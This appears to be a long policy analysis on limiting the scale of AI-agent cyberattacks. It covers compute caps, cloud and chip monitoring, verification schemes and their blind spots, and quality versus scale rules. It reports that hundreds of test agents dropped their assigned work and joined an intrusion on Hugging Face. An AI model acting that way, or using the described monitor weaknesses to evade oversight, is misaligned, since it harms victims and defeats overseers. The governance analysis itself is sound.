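| Tokens per day | The model's provider | Partly, but a better model achieves more per token | No |
| FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) | Roughly, the owner of the chips | Partly, but better algorithms achieve more per operation | No |
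| Chip-hours | The cloud company, from its billing records | No, because newer chips run many more copies | No |
| Spending | Whoever sends the bill | No, because prices fall quickly | No |
| Distinct targets contacted | The targets and network operators; the model's provider in part | Mostly | Somewhat |

Units based on hardware and money become unreliable measures of deployment scale the fastest. In benchmarks reported by NVIDIA, a GB300 chip supports about 41 times as many agents as an H200, so a chip-hour limit would be about 41 times looser for an attacker with the newer chips. A $10,000 spending limit would allow 117 long runs on Claude Opus 4.6, or more than 8,000 on the cheaper and weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

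Tokens are a steadier measure, but a limit would have to specify which tokens count. In the median request that SemiAnalysis recorded from coding agents, 99.7% of the tokens were input, and most of that input was text the chips had already processed. Counting repeated input would penalise long sessions that use little computation. Counting only the tokens an agent writes would miss most of the computation when it reads a lot of new text, such as a program's source code.

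The number of distinct targets is the measure closest to what a government cares about, since it is the *S/b* in the harm formula. But a limit of 100 new organisations a day would have allowed both the Hugging Face intrusion and the 2025 espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. It would not restrict building an exploit offline, which requires no contact with a target. It would also stop search engines and price-comparison services from working.

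### Why "one agent" has no settled meaning

A researcher with complete logs can count every running copy that has its own task and memory, but a legal limit needs a definition that still works when the people it applies to want a low count.

Arbel and colleagues identify six difficulties. In their story about a slow internet connection, eighteen copies of Claude work with an Alexa, an outside mapping service, and agents built on GPT and Qwen models. Three months later, FBI agents tell the owner that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

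The most obvious difficulty in counting agents is that one agent can launch others. The developer of Kimi K2.5 advertises that the model can direct up to 100 helper agents, so one customer request could count as one agent or 101. Agents built on different companies' models can also work together, and then each company sees only the agents that use its own models.

Agents are also hard to count because some last for years and others for minutes. If a rule allowed 100 agents at once and each lasted one minute, a user could run 144,000 in a day. An agent that lasts longer may have its weights, instructions and memories all replaced over time, and it is unclear when it becomes a different agent. It is also unclear what counts as a copy, since a copy may include only the model's weights, or also its instructions, or the whole conversation so far.

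Finally, outsiders can only infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

That last difficulty matters to Arbel and colleagues because they want the law to treat a group of AI systems as one agent if its members pursue the same goals. They argue that a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goal. This makes sense for assigning blame, but it could badly mislead someone measuring scale. When hundreds of agents dropped their own projects to join the attack on Hugging Face, a count based on shared goals would have treated them as one agent, so it would have fallen sharply just as the attack became more dangerous.

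One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and sign its official actions with a digital certificate. A regulator could then limit each corporation's computing power without deciding how many agents were inside it. This would help with companies that want to operate legally, but criminals would have no reason to register.

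### What Aguirre's cap covers

A limit on computation avoids having to define what counts as an agent. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments limit the rate at which any AI system computes its outputs to 10<sup>20</sup> floating-point operations per second. A separate limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would apply to the total computation behind an output, including training. Both limits would apply to the companies that build and host models, not to their users.

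The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Aguirre does not present it as a defence against cyberattacks. But it is one of the few proposed limits on inference that specify a number.

Companies would also have to report models that run at more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Aguirre equates this with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost around $5 million.

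Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. The computation includes every calculation that could have changed the output. If the system drew on another AI's output, the calculations behind that output count too, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

Under this definition, agents that never communicate would count separately, so a company could serve millions of unrelated customers without reaching the cap. Agents that share a message board, like those in the Hugging Face intrusion, would count together. But if human operators kept rewriting the agents' instructions, each rewrite would break the chain of calculations, and the measured rate could be lower for the same amount of work.

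The appendixes also give a shortcut, which is to approximate the rate as the total speed of the cluster running the model. If the cluster serves many unrelated customers, this would give a very different answer from the full definition.

The definition also needs refining because it describes the rate as the change in the total computation behind successive outputs, and that total includes training. Suppose an agent reads a message from a different model for the first time, and that model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If the agent replies within a second, its rate under a literal reading is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP/s, a million times the cap. This is presumably unintended, and the standards bodies that Aguirre wants to write the detailed rules would have to exclude such cases.

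### Seven hundred agents against the cap

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Assume that their model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, which is typical of a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, and that each agent processes 50 tokens a second. These are assumptions about size and speed, and the real figures may be quite different. The total rate is then

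$$700 \times 50 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

This is about 1/14,000 of the cap. Ten million such agents would reach the cap, and 100,000 would reach the level at which companies must report.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Rate for 700 agents (FLOP/s) | Times below the cap | Times below the reporting level |
|---|---|---|---|
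| As above | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 14,000 | 140 |
| A model ten times as large | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,400 | 14 |
| 1,160 tokens a second per agent, all newly processed | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 620 | 6 |
| Full speed of 500 H200 chips | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 200 | 2 |

The third row uses the speed an agent needs to process 100 million tokens in a day, which overstates the computation because chips can reuse most of their earlier work. The last row uses Aguirre's shortcut of counting the whole cluster's speed, and assumes 1.4 agents per chip. Its rate is about 70 times the first row's for the same 700 agents, because chips running agents spend much of their time waiting for data.

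If the 700 agents used a model ten times as large, running at 1,160 tokens a second, they would exceed the reporting level but reach only about one-sixtieth of the cap.

The cap would also allow more capable AI over time unless governments kept lowering it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, holding capability constant would require lowering the cap within five years to about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the level at which reporting would begin today. Aguirre accepts that in that case a limit on computation might not be useful for very long.

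### What model providers can see

A company that runs its own closed model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is in the best position to check how much compute an attacker is using. It counts tokens for billing and knows which account sent each request. It can estimate how many copies an account is running from requests that overlap in time. It can also read what the agents are doing, unless it has promised not to keep or inspect customers' data. It may see the names of their targets, because the model writes an agent's commands before the customer's computer carries them out.

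An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening several accounts if the provider can't tell that they belong to the same person. The attacker may also use several providers or buy access from a reseller, and each provider sees only its own share of the activity. If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no model provider has records of its use.

Records also have to reach someone who can act on them in time. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it had their transcripts, but the intrusion still lasted four and a half days. Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign took ten days.

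### What cloud companies can see

Attackers can run an open-weight model on chips rented from a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these companies know about their customers. Its proposals concern the largest users of AI and leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model.

| Information | Does the cloud company usually have it? | How easily could a customer falsify it? |
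|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it is possible to fake |
| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes | Very hard, since bills depend on it |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Possible, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and the model in use | No, by design | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues think a cloud company could probably use this information to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference, and to estimate how much computation each customer used. But it usually couldn't tell which model a customer was running or for what purpose. A customer whose agents attack hospitals could rent the same chips for the same hours, and draw the same power, as one whose agents answer students' questions.

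A cloud company can partly make up for not knowing what its customers are doing by checking who they are. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and for riskier ones they may commission reports on who really owns a company. Heim and colleagues suggest similar checks for customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, which they consider practical because there are so few of them. A criminal group that needs eight chips would be among a far larger number of customers, and checking them all as thoroughly would cost much more. Once a cloud company identifies an attacker, it can easily close the account.

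The United States has just begun to regulate rented computing power, though not to limit deployment scale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 the government had not treated renting out computing power over the internet as an export. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, changed this in November. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on chips.

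According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, using Aguirre's figure of about 1,000 trillion operations a second for each chip and assuming 16-bit numbers.

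The rule counts data centres together if they share resources as a single system, which is meant to stop a company from avoiding the limit by spreading its computing across several sites. But the rule regulates access to computing power rather than its use, applies only to customers from certain countries, and depends on what the supplier knows. Someone who rents eight chips for an attack would be far below the limit wherever they were based.

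### How states might check each other

Checking a rival state's compliance is harder, because the state may help its companies cheat and will not want inspectors to see their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into four parts. An inspector must confirm that the reported work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did no unreported work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

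Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could each provide separate evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

These layers are meant for large-scale activity, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They acknowledge that small deployments of leading models might also be dangerous, and think the chip features and data-copying devices might eventually check those too. Power sensors probably could not, because a small operation's power use could be smaller than their margin of error. Whistleblowers are also less likely to help, since a small operation needs few people and most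 of them may be loyal.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a limit on how much data groups of chips can exchange. The groups must keep exchanging updates to train a large model, but they can work almost independently when the model only answers requests. On two linked machines with two chips each, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged around 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would slow training enormously and barely affect answering requests.

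Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to need less communication. It cut the data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the training. A more basic weakness is that the monitoring software runs on machines controlled by the company under inspection, so they call the prototype "trivially spoofable".

The main problem with using this method to limit cyberattacks is that it deliberately allows inference. AI agents carry out attacks through inference, and the monitor can't distinguish one model's inference from another's. Even agents that cooperate may exchange too little data to reach the limit of 1 megabyte a second. The agents in the Hugging Face case sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and these would have had to average about 6 megabytes each to reach that limit.

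Newer designs keep evidence of what a data centre was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The inspector would keep the hashes and could later pick some at random. The operator, who would store the data itself, would then have to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work to see whether it gave the same results.

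The chance of finding a false record follows the repeated-attempts formula, with each random check as one attempt. If 0.1% of records were false, an inspector making 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one. Small operations are harder to find. At NVIDIA's rate of 57.5 agents per GB300, 700 agents would need about 12 chips. If they were hidden in a data centre with 100,000 chips and produced a proportional share of the records, 3,200 checks would have only a 32% chance of finding one of their records. Reaching 96% would take about 27,000 checks.

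Those figures also assume that the operator lies about the work. If a cloud company's customer uses a permitted model for an attack, the company can truthfully report that the model was answering requests, and the data would match every hash. To detect the attack, someone would have to read the records and recognise it.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats that case as the hardest to detect. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, reveal too little about what an AI system is being used for. The proposed system would record enough to identify every run of a model, then examine a random sample. AI inspectors could search the sample for banned uses, and search old records again as the inspectors improved.

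None of these systems is ready to use against a determined state:

| Method | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Could start soon, but effectiveness unknown |
| Chip features, data-copying devices and power sensors | Whether chips did the work their owner reported | Some chip features exist; the complete systems need more research |
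| Limits on links between chips | Whether chips are training a large model | Prototype with four chips |
| Hashes of a data centre's traffic | Whether the operator's records are complete and accurate | Design only; a demonstration device might take a small team a few months |
| Cankaya's full system | Whether anyone is using a permitted model for a banned purpose | Working draft |

### How small a damaging operation can be

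The proposed thresholds are much larger than the computing power a serious attack needs. The table converts the thresholds to numbers of H100 chips, using Aguirre's figure for the H100's speed.

| Operation or threshold | Approximate size in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 700 agents, counting only the arithmetic they need | 7 |
| 700 agents, at 1.4 per chip | 500 |
| US rule on remote access | 750 |
| Aguirre's reporting level | 1,000 |
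| Activity that Baker and colleagues aim to check | Thousands, for several months |
| Aguirre's cap | 100,000 |

The gap is wider once duration is included. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, while 500 chips running for the four and a half days of the Hugging Face intrusion provide 54,000, less than 2% as many. Some attacks use even less compute. Heelan spent about $150 on the hardest exploit in his experiment, and the prototype AI worm used the equivalent of two chips per run.

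A government could lower the threshold, but the limit would soon cover almost everyone who uses AI chips. A limit equivalent to seven H100s would apply to any standard server with eight H100s. If Nvidia's 15 to 20 million recent data-centre chips were all in servers of that size, there would be around 2 million servers to monitor.

Suppose attackers were using 100 of those servers, and a very good detector flagged 99% of the attackers' servers and 1% of the others. It would catch 99 of the attackers' servers but also raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. These error rates are invented, but even a far better detector would have the same problem, because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary work.

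### Privacy and legitimate hacking

Checks that reveal less about a customer are also worse at identifying attacks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor records only how much data passes between machines, and Aguirre's scheme would need only measurements of how the chips are being used. To tell an attack from a student's homework, someone usually has to look at what the agents are reading and writing, which may include medical records, trade secrets or an unreleased product's source code.

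Cankaya proposes examining the evidence inside the data centre. Confidential data would never leave, even in encrypted form. Each side would process the same records on its own equipment, and the results would be released only if they matched. In most cases the inspector would learn only that the sampled records had passed.

Neither side could simply trust a chip the other had made. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The design therefore relies on glass fibres and other parts that people can inspect under a microscope, and on guards and cameras. Cankaya hopes it will cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

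Even an inspector who could read everything would sometimes struggle to identify an attack. A security firm testing a bank's defences may give its agents the same instructions as a criminal trying to rob the bank. The bank has agreed to the firm's test, but the agents' records may not show this. A criminal can also falsely claim permission in the instructions. The inspector would have to check with the bank, which is feasible for a handful of cases but not for thousands a day.

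Mistakes would be especially serious between states. A record might fail a check because of cheating, a software bug or a single faulty memory chip. The agreement could soon collapse if the inspector treats every failure as cheating, but if it accepts technical faults as an excuse, cheaters will claim them. Cankaya wants states to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, but leaves the details open.

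Baker and colleagues warn that the monitoring system could do harm by exposing sensitive information or concentrating power. They suggest that a system able to shut down chips should require approval from several parties.

### Computing power that nobody has declared

Even a perfect record of every declared data centre would miss chips that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues address it, but only for hidden sites or scattered collections with the computing power of thousands of chips. An attacker may need only a single server in an office, which is much harder to find.

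Aguirre hopes to solve this with controls inside the chips. A chip could require regular permission to keep running, and stop when the permission expired. Each permission could cover a fixed amount of computation, which would limit the total amount, and a separate control could limit how fast the chip computes. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the sender.

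These controls would apply wherever the chip was, even if it had been smuggled. Aguirre thinks software updates could add a first version to many existing chips, but a more secure version would require new ones. Owners could avoid the controls by keeping their old chips and refusing the updates. As ordinary computers become more powerful, they will be able to run models that now need specialised hardware. Governments would then have to extend the controls to ordinary computers or accept more attacks that the controls don't cover.

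An intruder could steal computing power by secretly running agents on a company's chips, which would be in a declared data centre and have valid permission to run. The company would then unknowingly file incorrect reports. A system that compared all the traffic with the reported work might reveal the intruder, but a limit on how many chips each customer can rent would not.

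## Should limits apply to scale, to model quality or to both?

The main AI laws regulate models but don't limit how many copies anyone may run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds that Europe, the United States and Britain have used, and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Lawmakers had good reasons for this choice, but those reasons have weakened as models have become better at using larger token budgets.

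### Thresholds on training compute

The EU's AI Act classes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a "systemic risk" by default. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

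California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and that New York switched to California's wording in March 2026. Illinois has a similar law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as follows: companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check that evidence.

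None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. They only require tests and paperwork for models above their thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling, through a treaty that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval from 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. But people could keep using existing models, so the treaty would freeze model quality and leave scale mostly unrestricted. It would hardly affect an attacker using today's best open-weight model.

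The best argument for a training compute threshold is practical. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts and a regulator can verify it afterwards. A capability test can't be run until the model exists. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, because large training runs cost millions of dollars. The article recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

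The filter becomes outdated quickly. By the article's figures, better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in two and a half years. Companies also keep training bigger models. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

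These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). A higher threshold would cover fewer harmless models, but it would also miss more of the small, dangerous ones. DeepSeek's models, for example, fell below California's threshold even though US government tests found them much easier to hijack than OpenAI's or Anthropic's (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California will review its threshold every year from 2027.

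### How inference gets round a threshold

The argument that more inference can lift a model over a threshold relies on an estimate, cited by Ord, that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more training. Ten thousand times more inference is four tenfold increases, so it would improve performance as much as 81 to 10,000 times more training. Ord assumes 1,000 times, which would let a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. On the same estimate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need 10 to 125 times the usual inference to match one at the EU's threshold, and 100 to 16,000 times to match one at California's.

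When each task uses more inference compute, the same chips can handle fewer tasks. Extra inference can therefore turn a large operation with a weak model into a small operation with a strong one, but a large operation with a strong model requires far more compute.

Ord would still keep the thresholds. Models with a lot of training also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above them. Gains from inference also tend to level off after compute increases by a few factors of ten. AISI's results support both points, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones while stronger models continued to improve.

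The simplest reform Ord considers is to test models with the amount of inference that real users might buy. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account. Ord also considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup>, for models trained to reason at length, but worries that this would make a clear rule less clear. This second threshold would also cover many models, because most leading developers now train their models this way.

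A third possibility is to drop the proxy and regulate models by what they can do in tests with large budgets. Ord notes that the EU could do this under its existing law but California couldn't. The European Commission can add models to the systemic-risk list based on their measured capabilities, number of users, scalability or access to tools. These criteria are the closest the AI Act comes to covering scale, but they only determine which models carry extra duties and don't limit how much anyone uses them.

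It is also unclear how far these laws cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Ord reads the EU threshold as requiring oversight only once a model goes on the market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean in practice. After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September the state's governor ordered officials to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent checks, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

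*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, is named after the difference between what a model's training compute suggests it can do and what it can do with extended inference. One example is a hacking agent built on a model below the threshold. It passes a safety test at the standard budget, and then its user gives it tools, web access and far more tokens. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning for high-risk uses.

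The main evidence for the gap is that DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 with only 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because o1 also reasons at length, so the comparison may reflect efficient training more than inference. The declared budget would apply to each call to the model, but a 100-million-token attack consists of hundreds of calls, and an attacker can run many at once. A modest budget per call would therefore limit neither the tokens spent on a target nor the number of copies. Testing at large budgets is the most useful of the three reforms, and it works for open-weight models too, if the tests use budgets that attackers could afford.

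### Restricting access to strong models

A company that runs its own model can offer the model's full abilities to only some customers. In November, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is on general sale and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. In the harm formula, this lowers *p* for unapproved users but not for approved defenders.

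That arrangement works only if the safeguards hold and the weights stay secret. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and instead removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still well above its predecessor's 33%.

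If the score were the chance of success per attempt, an attacker could make up for the cut with 12% more attempts, and the new model would still succeed about two and a half times as often as the old one. The average may hide a deeper cut on the hardest tasks, but on these figures Moonshot gave up a small part of a large gain. Someone could also train the model further on the missing material. The removal affects all users, so defenders such as a hospital's security team lose the same skills as criminals.

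### Limits on scale

Companies already cap usage, mainly for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out scarce chips. In documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest allows up to 10 million. If repeated input counts towards the limit, an account on the lowest tier could finish less than half of a 100-million-token run in a day, while one on the highest could finish 144 such runs. OpenAI's customers qualify for higher tiers once they have paid more, and $1,000 is enough for the top one. That amount won't stop a criminal gang, so a cap designed for security would have to depend on who the customer is.

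Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference, including token accounting, customer licences and rate limits. Fifteen use technology that is already in commercial use. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and the ratings come from commercial services, so they don't apply to an open-weight model on private hardware. This work is at an early stage, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

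A government could also require companies to report large deployments of agents, as Aguirre proposes for any system above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. These reports would help investigators after an attack, but they would describe only what the company expected to happen. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it expected tens of thousands of agents to take a test, each working alone and without internet access.

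Researchers who study "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision, made seven recommendations in 2026. The most relevant is to tighten access to models, computing power and money, with identity checks that account for the possibility that a customer is an AI agent. They also want governments to track what such agents can do, share information about incidents, fund countermeasures, and help utilities and hospitals defend themselves. They recommend that states using these agents research how to keep control of them and require senior officials to approve high-risk operations in advance.

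They expect such systems to coordinate huge numbers of copies, but none of the seven recommendations would cap the number of copies or tokens. Across the table, most numerical limits come from people worried about AI in general, while the limits designed for cyber risk mostly concern who gets access.

| Limit | Who adopted or proposed it | Acts on | Meant for cyber risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | EU, California | Quality | As one risk among several |
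| Ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Scher and colleagues | Quality | No, for superintelligence |
| Tests at large inference budgets | Ord, Caparelli Piochi | Quality | Partly |
| Full abilities for approved customers only | Anthropic | Quality | Yes, and for biology |
| Leaving cyberattack material out of training | Moonshot | Quality | Yes |
| Rate limits and customer licences | AI companies; Ansari assesses them as regulation | Scale | No |
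| Cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | Aguirre | Scale | No, for superintelligence |
| Identity checks that cover AI agents | Researchers on autonomous cyber agents | Both | Yes |

### Four cases

Suppose that, with 100 million tokens per target, a strong model breaches 20% of its targets and a weak one breaches 1%. A small operation attacks 10 targets a week and a large one attacks 10,000. We can compare a quality rule, which keeps strong models from unapproved users, with a scale rule, which limits each unapproved customer to 100 billion tokens a week, enough to attack 1,000 targets.

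| Operation | Expected breaches a week | Quality rule | Scale rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, few copies | 2 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Strong model, many copies | 2,000 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Weak model, many copies | 100 | Misses it | Catches it |
| Weak model, few copies | 0.1 | Misses it | Misses it |

**A strong model with few copies** suits a spy who wants to breach one particular company, or a criminal who needs one exploit for a worm. Even two breaches a week could do enormous damage if one of them is the breach the attacker needs. Only the quality rule helps. Tightening the scale rule wouldn't work, because the whole operation uses a billion tokens a week, which is less than a software engineer uses when spending $300 a day on Claude Opus 4.6. The quality rule most burdens independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, who may have no organisation to vouch for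 them.

Both rules apply to many copies of a strong model, which is useful because the scale rule still cuts the expected breaches from 2,000 to 200 if an attacker gets past the access checks with a stolen account. The legitimate users who would suffer are those running huge searches for flaws, such as OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. They are few and well known, so a regulator could exempt them fairly easily.

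The weak model with many copies causes 50 times as many breaches as the strong model with few, but a limit on model quality would not cover it. The British description of this autumn's attacks, with cheap open models and familiar methods, fits this case best. This is in principle the strongest argument for limiting scale, but these attackers can avoid the limit by running open-weight models themselves. A limit on scale would also restrict honest customers, such as a company with 100 engineers who each spend $300 a day on tokens. Since ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all of this autumn's attacks, helping small organisations to install updates may well prevent more harm than a limit would.

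A scale rule for this case should limit tokens rather than copies. If it limited copies, the attacker could run a hundredth as many and use the same trillion tokens on 100 targets, hoping that the extra inference per target would make the weak model perform like a strong one.

A few copies of a weak model fall under neither the scale limit nor the quality limit, and they should stay exempt. They are expected to cause one breach every ten weeks, and a rule strict enough to prevent that would cover almost everyone who uses AI.

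### A quota that falls as capability rises

A government could link the two limits, so that the permitted volume falls as a model's measured skill at hacking rises. The harm formula suggests how to set the quota. Let *A* be the number of breaches a week that the government would tolerate if a customer used the whole quota for attacks. The most tokens the customer may use is then

$$S_{\max} = A \times \frac{b}{p(b)}$$

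If *A* is 1, the strong model's quota is 500 million tokens a week, enough for five targets, and the weak model's is 10 billion, enough for 100. This rule would restrict the first three operations in the table but not the fourth. A new model that succeeded twice as often would automatically get half the quota. Quotas would therefore change gradually with model quality, whereas a training threshold treats models just below and just above it quite differently.

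The result depends on the token budget that testers choose. In AISI's hypothetical case, a model succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens and 30% of the time on 50 million. It therefore averages one success per 40 million tokens at the small budget and one per 167 million at the large one. A regulator who tested only at the large budget would set the quota about four times too high for an attacker targeting many easy victims. The test should cover a range of budgets, and the quota should be based on the one with the most successes per token.

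Developers would also gain from low scores, because a model that did badly in the test would get a larger quota and so earn more money. They might therefore test half-heartedly or with poor agent software, so outside testers would have to do the measuring. California is considering requiring outside testing but doesn't yet do so.

The strong model's weekly quota would be far too strict if it applied to every kind of work, because the engineer who spends $300 a day would use it up in a day and a half. It would have to cover only requests that look like hacking and come from unverified customers. The quota would then depend on the same filters and identity checks as restricted access, and would mainly limit the damage when they fail. Even then, it would do little about attacks that need only one success, such as a worm with a finished exploit.

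The most serious objection is that the quota would restrict defenders more than attackers. People who follow the rules would face the tightest limits on the best models, and defenders need to use those models heavily to find flaws before attackers do. Attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it without a quota.

Supporters could reply that verified defenders would be exempt, and that closed models are still some months ahead of open ones. During those months, defenders could use the best models at full volume while unverified users could not. This reply works well for large companies but poorly for volunteers, unless someone pays for their verification as well as their tokens. The head start is also less useful while maintainers are known to have fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them.

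The reply doesn't help with open-weight models, because publishing the weights removes any limit on *S*. The only way to limit expected harm is then to keep *p* low before release, so a combined rule becomes a ceiling on quality for these models. This would deprive small organisations of cheap models they could use for defence. A government could impose the ceiling on its own developers, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, so a European or American ban on publishing weights wouldn't bind them.
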